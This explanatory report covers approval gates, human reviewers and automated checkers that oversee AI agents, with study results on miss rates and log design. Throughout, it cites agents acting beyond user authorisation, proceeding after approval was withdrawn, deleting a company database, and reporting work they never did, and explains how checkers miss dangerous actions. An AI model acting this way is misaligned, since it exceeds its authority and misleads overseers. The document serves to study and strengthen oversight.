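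Google's Agent Development Kit had a different fault. When an agent asked for two cancellations at once and both approvals came back in one reply, only one cancellation went through. This happened in all three tasks with all three models. When the approvals arrived separately, both cancellations went through. Smaller tests of OpenAI's toolkit and LangGraph found no lost approvals.

The researchers also tested public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting business software. They selected 100 and could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59. Four of these, or 6.8%, performed the protected action after "Reject". One sent a customer a reply, one queued the creation of a video and one published a social media post, all without checking which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection path but then marked the item as "Approved", which was fixed by changing that word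 to "Pending".

All four would have passed an inspection that only checked for a gate. The mistake is easy to make because an approval step may only record an answer. In Elastic's workflow software, for example, the step outputs "true" or "false", and later steps have to test that value. If the developer forgets the test, the workflow waits for the clerk's answer and then continues even if the answer is no.

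These rates do not measure how often gates fail in ordinary use, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to cause trouble and n8n workflows whose approval paths they could interpret. The CrewAI tests, in which half of approvals failed, reused 42 proposals under many conditions. The paper opens with imagined failures in military planning and spacecraft control, but the researchers tested no such systems and ran their experiments on copies or with intercepted services. The study is good evidence that these faults exist and of how they arise. Estimating how common they are would require tests of many independent deployments.

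### Approvals that have gone stale

An approval that was sound when the clerk gave it can be wrong by the time the software acts on it. Deng and colleagues tested this with a bank transfer that a customer had approved on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account. While the run was paused, another authorised payment reduced the balance. When the run resumed, the agent framework, Agno, still sent the transfer and broke the condition. This happened in all four constructed cases with each of the three models, although the researchers had to adapt the procedure for two of the models.

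In a related test, the customer withdrew one transfer and approved another before the run resumed. The software sent the withdrawn transfer before it processed the new message. A company therefore needs a way to cancel the pending approval directly, since the agent may process a message too late.

Agents often fail to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro gave agents 18 tasks and, in 36 runs per model, withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. In most runs the agents could not have discovered the change with their ordinary tools, but where they could, both models still went ahead more than half the time. With a timely notice, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in one run and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in none. The notice helped two smaller models less.

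A notice can also go missing, so the service that carries out the action should check the approval again. In separate coding tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission to release software just before the release. A service that checked only the software's version published all 12 releases from the three strongest models, while one that also rechecked the permission published none. The check and the action must be a single operation, or something could change between them.

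LangChain tells developers to reread prices, inventory and policies after a long pause. But rejecting an action because anything has changed would block much legitimate work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine audit update that changes a file's version number without affecting whether the file is fit for use. Likewise, a supplier's new telephone number should not cancel an approved payment, but a new account number should. The approval should list the facts it depends on, and the software should check those.

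### Testing a gate

To test a gate, a company can run the workflow until it pauses, copy its state, then approve the action in one copy and reject it in the other. Because both copies start from the same state, any difference in the result comes from the decision. The tester should then check the supplier's record and the dummy payment service, because a log can show a rejection even though the payment went out, and an agent can report work it never did.

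The tester should also break parts of the gate on purpose. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an approval queue she built to hold decisions her agents were not allowed to make. An audit found that some scripts carried on when a required component was missing. She recommends disabling each component in turn, trying every other route to the action, and running these tests in an isolated environment so that a failed test does no damage. Her evidence comes from her own systems and does not show how common the problem is.

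For changes of bank details, the tests could include these:

| Situation | Clerk's decision | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary change | Approve | The new account is on file, and nothing else has changed |
| The same change from the same starting state | Reject | The old account is still on file, and no payment goes to the new one |
| Changes for two suppliers at once | Approve both in one reply | Both new accounts are on file |
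| Changes for two suppliers at once | Approve one and reject the other | Only the approved account is new |
| The proposed account number changes after the decision | Approve | The old account is still on file, and the clerk gets a new request |
| The clerk withdraws the approval before the run resumes | Approve, then withdraw | The old account is still on file |
| The program restarts during the wait | Approve | The change happens once, and the supplier gets one email |
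| The approval system is switched off | None | The old account is still on file |

A few runs of each test may be enough to find a fault in the framework or the workflow, because such faults tend to recur under the same conditions. Occasional lapses by the model take more runs to find. If a model leaves 2% of approved changes unfinished, the company needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). Deng and colleagues calculate that a model that carried out no rejected action in 100 runs could still have a true rate of doing so as high as 3.7%.

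## What human reviewers catch and miss

An approval gate can let a harmful action through even when the software works correctly, because the human reviewer may approve it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding by Pan and colleagues that 74% of 86 deployed agent systems rely mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### The study with 1,053 testers

The largest test of approval prompts comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code. In August 2026 it announced that an automated check would replace step-by-step approval as the default on most of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the test as support for the change. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real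 one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval did no damage.

The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time, but after 50 or more prompts the rate fell to about 5%. The check on changes of bank details breaks even at a detection rate of about 8%, so at 5% even that check would cost more than it saved.

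The decline looks like approval fatigue, in which attention fades as requests pile up, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since testers near the beginning of a session approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

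Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly. The testers were not working on their own code, and people who know they are in a test environment may reasonably worry less about what a command could destroy. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, although not on what, and this may have made them more careful than usual. With so many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. There is more uncertainty about whether the figure applies to a developer with a live database or a clerk with a telephone.

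Reviewers did much better in the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where volunteers who saw only a short description of each action still stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. Their only task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers had coding to finish and met a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to how approvals work in a job.

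### What users approve

Anthropic also published data from ordinary use, in which users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure is weak evidence by itself, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans and form an opinion about them. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

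Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules covered programs such as Python, which can run nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong,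 so they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

Users who switch off approvals may still be supervising the agent. According to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They may have started watching the agent and stepping in when needed instead of clicking to approve each action, which could be safer if they notice problems in time.

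### Attention and automation bias

Psychologists and engineers described these problems long before language models existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators of automated factories and power plants, whose remaining job was to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. She cited experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where little happens. She concluded that people can't monitor for rare faults, so automatic alarms have to do it.

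Her second point is that the operator can judge only whether the computer's result seems acceptable. A company automates a decision because the computer makes it faster or better than a person, and then asks a person to confirm that the computer is right. That person can't repeat the computer's reasoning in the time available. An employee who approves an agent's 200-line program after reading it for a minute is in much the same position.

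Bainbridge also doubted that paperwork keeps people alert. Plants required operators to write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Clerks could likewise fill in the written reasons that IMDA suggests for high-risk approvals without thinking, typing "checked, OK" each time.

Unlike a dial, an approval prompt requires an answer, but it usually arrives while the person is busy with something else, which makes inattention more likely. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, occurs when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept what the system proposes without checking it enough. They found both problems in experts and beginners, and simple practice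 did not cure complacency, so a company can't solve the problem just by choosing experienced reviewers.

### Whether adding a person improves the result

Many experiments have compared people working with AI against people or AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured each difference as *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A *g* of 0.5 usually counts as a medium effect.

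People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). The same researchers had found similar values in 2024 (0.64 and −0.23) in an almost entirely different set of studies that mostly used older kinds of AI.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, a person and an AI working together usually did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding a human reviewer to an accurate agent can therefore make the work less accurate, because the reviewer overrules good answers as well as bad ones. The clerk in the invoice workflow, for example, might change matches that the agent had got right.

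A reviewer who slightly lowers the accuracy of routine work can still be worth employing if they occasionally stop a very large loss, which most of these experiments did not measure. The unfavourable comparison is also based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, and effects varied widely between experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made small checks.

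Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is a correlation, and the studies with divided work may have differed in other ways. Still, the finding fits the invoice example well, because a clerk who rings the supplier adds information the agent did not have.

### How developers oversee agents

Laboratory tasks leave out much of what supervisors do at work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Microsoft researchers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The researchers found four kinds of oversight work, only two of which take place during or after the agent's run.

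Before giving the agent a task, developers set limits and wrote standing instructions, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then worked out a plan with it, often dividing the job into small pieces they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it ran. Afterwards they reviewed the result, which they talked about more than any other part of the work.

Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code. One developer spent a long time trying to understand a program in order to make a change as small as a font size. Each correction also created more reading, since an agent asked to fix one fault might alter other parts of the program. One participant nevertheless read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him or her to know exactly how the code worked. Others used shortcuts:

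| Shortcut | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Judge the agent's plan and assume that it followed it | Steps where the agent departed from the plan |
| Take passed tests as proof that the code is correct | Faults that no test covers |
| Skim the output, the summary and the agent's explanation | Small errors, and explanations that do not match the work |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | Errors that only a specialist would recognise |

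Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. Some shortcuts are better than others. Passed tests are good evidence when someone has checked that they cover what the program must do, and one developer argued that with complete tests nobody would need to read the code. Trusting an agent's work in an unfamiliar area is harder to defend. One participant released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

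The interviews show that experienced people use these shortcuts, but they don't measure how often the shortcuts fail. Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, and all the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so watching them work seemed unnecessary. Agents can now run for hours, and not watching them during that time leaves much more to review at the end.

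*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with 36 people overseeing a coding agent, suggests how relying on tests can fail. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, a fault that causes no visible error. They sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task although their success at finding defects varied substantially, so a manager would have learned very little by asking whether they were sure.

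Reviewers who see only the finished product can also miss what an agent did along the way. *From Delegation to Action Approval* distinguishes the code an agent writes from the actions it takes while writing it, whose effects may never appear in the code. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, for example, a reviewer could have read every line of its code changes that day without finding the deletion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues on similar grounds that people need to assess agents while the agents are running.

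### Twice the output and half the comments

The pressure on reviewers grows as agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Comparing each developer before and after adopting AI, the researchers attribute an increase of about 50% to the tools and cannot say how much of the rest AI caused.

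There were 3.1 times as many changes as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These shares apply to a much larger total of changes than before. Reviewers commented on roughly two-thirds more changes, so they had not given up on careful review. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 ÷ 0.11). The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and handled the extra work by approving about twice as many changes without comment.

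The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-assisted change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the new AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer did. The study can't separate these explanations because human and AI review changed at the same time.

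Reverts are also a poor measure of what reviewers miss, since someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change. Suppose 1,000 changes contain 20 serious faults, each in a different change, and staff notice and revert 15 of them. The revert rate is 1.5%. If the faults double to 40 but staff read less of the code and still notice only 15, the rate stays the same while the hidden faults increase from five to 25. He and colleagues point out that reverts don't capture all defects, incidents or code that will be hard to maintain. Reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, but the number of changes rose faster.

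*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that people wrote fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects as the volume of code grew.

### Asking for fewer and larger decisions

An organisation can reduce fatigue by asking people to approve fewer actions. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that constant approval requests lead to superficial consent, and that people's attention should be reserved for actions that are consequential, hard to reverse, very uncertain or likely to affect others, before they are taken. Anthropic wants to remove most approval prompts but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

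Reviewing plans is one way to do this. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single commands, which suggests that they take larger decisions more seriously, but no one has shown that they catch more harm this way. Reviewing plans also carries a risk, because developers in the Microsoft interviews treated a good plan as evidence of good work. This is a further reason to have software stop an agent that departs from its approved plan.

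Combining approvals also has to leave the reviewer with a real decision to make. If the invented company replaces 40 payment approvals with a daily list and a single button, one careless click can release all 40 payments. A better design would let a script clear the ordinary payments and give the clerk only the three that differ from their supplier's usual pattern.

Redesigning the reviewer's screen may help less than it seems to. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work from a long list of its steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Hossain and colleagues did reduce unsafe approvals, mostly by adding facts that the original screen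 had left out. Companies should measure what reviewers catch with a new screen, because reviewers may like it even if they don't catch more errors.

### Limiting the workload

He and colleagues advise companies to plan for review as carefully as for production, with targets for how much people review and how thoroughly. For example, if the invoice agent sends a clerk 300 unclear matches a month at five minutes each and 50 changes of bank details at 15 minutes each, the clerk needs 37.5 hours. If the number of invoices doubles and staff time doesn't, an even cut leaves seven and a half minutes for each change of bank details, which may be too little to reach the supplier by telephone. With a cap on how many cases the clerk reviews, the extra cases would wait or the company would hire someone before the clerk stopped making those calls.

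A company can also reduce the review workload by choosing an agent that is better at flagging its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test called READY, in which two systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 points when working alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A buyer comparing only accuracy would miss this difference, which amounts to 96 reviews per 1,000 cases.

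There is little direct evidence on where to set a cap. Anthropic's results suggest that 50 prompts in one session is too many, but the study did not test whether a break or a change of task would have restored attention. Even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so a cap can help a capable reviewer keep performing well but can't make up for uninformative requests. Caps also slow the work. Jason Bloomberg, a technology consultant, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Why ‘human in the loop’ falls short* (2026) that businesses will resist controls that need more time or labour. Bloomberg offers no data, but the company that He and colleagues studied kept up its pace by letting work bypass its human reviewers.

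### Planting errors to measure attention

A company can learn its reviewers' detection rate as Anthropic did, by putting a false request among the real ones and seeing whether anyone stops it. For the invoice workflow, this could be a request to change a supplier's bank details, sent from an email address that differs from the supplier's by one letter. The software must be unable to carry out the false request even if the clerk approves it, and someone should tell the clerk the result soon afterwards.

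A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches fraud. If a clerk catches 10 of 12 planted fraudulent requests in a year, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows the range to about 71% to 87%, so it makes more sense to measure a whole team than to rank its members. The company should also count how many legitimate requests the team rejects. The planted requests need to be as hard to detect as real fraud, or the result will overstate the team's detection rate.

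Planted errors might also keep people alert by making problems less rare. Bainbridge warned against planting too many, because operators will stop trusting a computer that is made to fail too often. A clerk who distrusts the agent may redo all of its work. The false requests should therefore appear to come from outsiders, as real fraud does, and staff should know that they are being tested. Knowing about the tests may also make them more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

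### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. The company could instead show the agent's answer only after the reviewer has decided. For a change of bank details, the clerk would ring the supplier and type in the account number the supplier gives before seeing the one the agent proposed. Software could then compare the two. A clerk who hadn't made the call would have no number to type, so this step is harder to fake than a click on "approve".

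The evidence for this is indirect. Shi and DiFranzo cite 2021 research by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing, which means designs that make people think before they accept a computer's advice. People may accept a recommendation when checking it takes more effort than relying on it, and interruptions help only if people engage with the recommendation instead of clicking through out of habit. The research concerned advice from AI, and an agent's finished work is often much longer and harder to judge independently.

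A reviewer who makes an independent judgement has to repeat part of the task. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Independent judgement is practical for 50 changes of bank details a month but not for 10,000 invoice matches. For long pieces of work, a reviewer can write down two or three expected results, such as the invoice total or what a program should do with an empty file, before opening the agent's version.

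### Keeping skills alive

Reviewers can recognise a bad answer only if they know what a good one looks like, and that knowledge fades when the agent does all the work. Bainbridge observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand. They relied on skills that the next generation would have no chance to learn. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. The most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators would get the least practice from real faults.

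Recent experiments support the concern about learning. Bodkin and colleagues report that Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and they were not significantly faster on average. This is stronger evidence that AI hinders people learning a skill than that it erodes the skills of experts.

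In the invoice workflow, each clerk could match 20 invoices a week by hand, which would take 100 minutes at five minutes each. Ordinary invoices would not prepare them for fraud, so they would also need invented fraud cases. Bainbridge noted that no simulator can include faults that nobody has foreseen, and recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar problems.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work they approve. An independent auditor chooses a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. The proposal is for companies that build the most advanced AI, and nobody has yet reported a trial, but a smaller version would take little effort. For example, the head of accounts payable could pick three approvals from last month and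 ask the clerk what evidence supported each one.

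## Automated review during a run and sampled audits afterwards

Human reviewers miss many dangerous requests, so a company can automate part of the review. A second model, the checker, reviews each action before the agent takes it, and people later audit a sample of the finished runs. Most of the evidence on checkers comes from coding agents.

### How auto mode decides on an action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design of one such checker in March 2026, and Anthropic's documentation from late November gives the current details. Suppose a developer types "clean up old branches", where a branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. The agent responds by asking to delete branches from the server the whole team uses. The decision then runs as follows:

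1. The program looks for a matching rule. The developer or the company can write rules that allow an action, deny it or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the checker.
2. If no rule matches, the program allows most actions that only read information, and most edits to files in the project folder, which the developer can review later.
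3. Everything else goes to the checker, which starts with a fast filter. The model answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model takes a slower second look and reasons about the case before deciding.
5. If the second look also ends in a block, the agent receives a denial with a reason and can try a safer way of doing the task.
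6. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the program goes back to asking the person.

The checker should deny the branch deletion, because the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer. If the checker returns no answer, the program blocks the action.

The limits in the last step matter because a blocked agent can try again. If a checker missed one dangerous action in six and judged each attempt independently, at least one of three attempts would get through 42% of the time. In March, the program ended an unattended run when it reached a limit. By November, it still refused the action but let the run continue, so a company that leaves agents working overnight may want its own rule for stopping them.

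### Why the checker does not see the agent's explanations

The checker receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's proposed actions. The program removes the agent's comments on those actions. An agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user approved it earlier, and a checker that read this could allow the deletion even if the user had never approved it. The program also removes the results of earlier tool calls, such as the text of web pages, because outsiders may have written them.

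Anthropic also tried giving the checker other combinations of inputs. When the checker also received the agent's comments and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. When it received only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest overeager ones but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Withholding information from the checker makes some actions harder for it to judge. If the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named a job, the checker cannot tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. The checker can also lose a user's instruction when the program condenses a long conversation, as happened to Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent. The documentation therefore recommends a deny rule for any limit that must always hold.

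### How often checkers are wrong

In Anthropic's first measurement, from March, the checker blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The second look applies only to actions the filter flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch overeager actions the filter let through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

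*Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used the same two-stage pattern in workflows with several agents. A small model screened each piece of work, and only what it flagged went to a larger model for review. The screen caught 91% to 95% of the errors the researchers had planted, and the rest passed without further review.

Even with a low false alarm rate, most blocks can be mistakes. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a checker with the March error rates would stop about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones. In a coding tool, a false alarm usually only means the agent has to try again, but in the invoice workflow it could delay a payment that a supplier is waiting for.

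In August, Anthropic reported that the checker's 89% detection rate in the study of paid testers did not vary with session length. The company also had Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, test the checker with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic made changes in response, the share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%.

OpenAI's Codex agent has a similar checker, which reviews only requests to act outside an isolated environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how it works with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside that environment. The checker approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven and asks the user about the other three. In OpenAI's own tests, the checker denied 90.3% of synthetic examples of overeager actions.

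Outside researchers found much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many requests did not make clear which items the agent was allowed to touch.

| Test | Actions the checker should have stopped | Share missed |
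|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Synthetic overeager actions | 10% |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 24 actions outside the permitted scope | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 84 actions outside the permitted scope | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 35 actions outside the permitted scope | 80% |

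Much of the difference comes from what each test counted as wrong. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that was in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that this meant only their own, and the agent proposed deleting another user's.

When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. Using a stronger model as the checker did not help in the same way. With Codex, for example, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. When the agents repeated the tasks with the written rules in place, they proposed no out-of-scope actions.

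The checkers could not have known the missing rules, so the high miss rates are better evidence that vague requests are dangerous than that the models have poor judgement. But people often make vague requests. For example, "Pay this week's invoices" leaves out which part of the business the agent may pay for, whether it may pay new suppliers and how much it may spend.

### Checking effects as well as commands

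Reading a command may not be enough for a checker to predict what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out and rebuilding a program. It deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because a separate file specifies what to delete.

Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks, using models from companies other than Anthropic as both the agent and the checker. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with the checker and 19.7% without it. The study tests auto mode's design but does not measure how well it works with Anthropic's models.

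The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the checker a short report of what changed. If the checker blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 6.7% of the tasks. A second set of tasks included harmless versions of dangerous commands. The checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it.

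Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the isolated environment, so the researchers switched off network access. The same idea could work for invoices if the agent first sent each batch of payments to the dummy payment service. The checker could then compare the resulting payments with the orders before any money moved.

### What a tired reviewer adds

Anthropic's August figures show how many commands both the testers and the checker caught. This number can be calculated by subtracting the commands that only one of them stopped from the published totals.

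| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the checker missed, or about 5%. Using both people and the checker would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the checker alone, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. But people would have had to keep answering prompts in all 1,053 sessions.

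If the checker and the people had made their mistakes independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16. A shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance, so the commands the checker missed were probably also harder for people to recognise.

A tired reviewer who looks at the same information as the checker therefore adds little. The result may not apply to an attentive reviewer with better information, such as a clerk who has phoned the supplier.

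### Independent review and self-checking

An organisation could also tell the agent to check its own work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with review by a separate model, testing seven coding models on two sets of automatically graded tasks. Without extra checks, the agents solved about 55% of the first set and 71% of the second.

In the self-checking designs, the harness asked the agent to check its work again when it tried to finish, or rejected the work and told it to continue. In the independent designs, a cheaper model started afresh with the task and the agent's changes, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent, but could not change the work itself.

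Independent review raised the average success rate by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on the first set and added 13% to 25% to the cost. On the second set, it raised the rate by 3.9 to 6.6 points and added at most 4% to the cost. The best self-checking design raised the rate by 6.0 points on the first set and 6.2 on the second, where it nearly matched the best result from independent review, but designs of its type raised costs by about half to three-quarters.

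In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern to find dates in a log, tested it and declared the work finished. A separate reviewer then tried a line in which the date came before the network address. The pattern missed that date, and the agent fixed the pattern. Self-checking can also do damage. Another agent, asked to recheck its work, failed its task because it sent test files to the live branches and left them there.

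Wu and colleagues found that separate review also reduced harm. When a system showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command and left the agent to undo anything harmful, harm remained in 35.3% of 102 dangerous tasks. The figure was 7.8% under Caper, where a separate checker decided whether the changes became permanent.

These experiments all used coding tasks, and Zhang and colleagues measured whether the agent finished the job, not whether it did anything dangerous. Still, the log example suggests why separate review would help with invoices. An agent that has misread an order will tend to check the payment against its own misreading, while a reviewer that starts from the original documents may read them correctly.

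### Errors that models share

A separate model is only partly independent, because models learn from similar data and make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random.

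Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another vendor may therefore help, but it probably won't make the checker's mistakes independent of the agent's. The study also found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same family, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

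A different type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models used as graders made nearly all the same confident errors as models designed only to choose from fixed options.

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the same Qwen model reviewed the work of two other Qwen models and five models from other companies. This provides a limited test of whether it matters that the reviewer and the agent come from the same model family. Averaged over the four designs, the Qwen agents gained about 13 points on the first set of tasks, while the others gained about 6. On the second set, the Qwen agents gained about 3 and the others about 7. The results do not show a consistent penalty for reviewing within a family, but the models differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

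Extra checkers help less when they make the same mistakes. Two checkers that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 5% if the second misses half of what the first missed. When Zhang and colleagues used four reviewers instead of one, accuracy on the first set rose by only 3.1 points, about half the gain from the first reviewer.

Giving the second check different evidence is likely to help more than changing its model. In the invoice workflow, one check could compare the invoice with the order, a script could look for repeated invoice numbers, and a clerk could confirm new bank details by phone. A misleading invoice might get past the first check without affecting the other two.

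### What a log must hold

An auditor who looks at a finished run needs a record of what the agent did and why the system allowed it. For each action in the invoice workflow, the log should hold:

- **The request.** The exact action and its values, the agent that made it, and the person or schedule that started the run.
- **The evidence.** The invoice, emails and supplier record as they stood at that moment, since someone may change them later.
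- **The decision.** Whether a rule, a checker or a person allowed the action, the reason, and the versions of the rules and models in use.
- **The effect.** The record before and after the action, any payment or message that left the company, and any later correction.
- **The gaps.** Anything the logging software could not observe.

The reports Caper gives its checker are a good model for the last two items. They list changed files, attempted network connections and the output that users could see, and give the number of events left out. If a command prints a password, the report records the type of secret but not the password. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, so it is practical for people to read. The company should still keep the raw record for cases that need a closer look.

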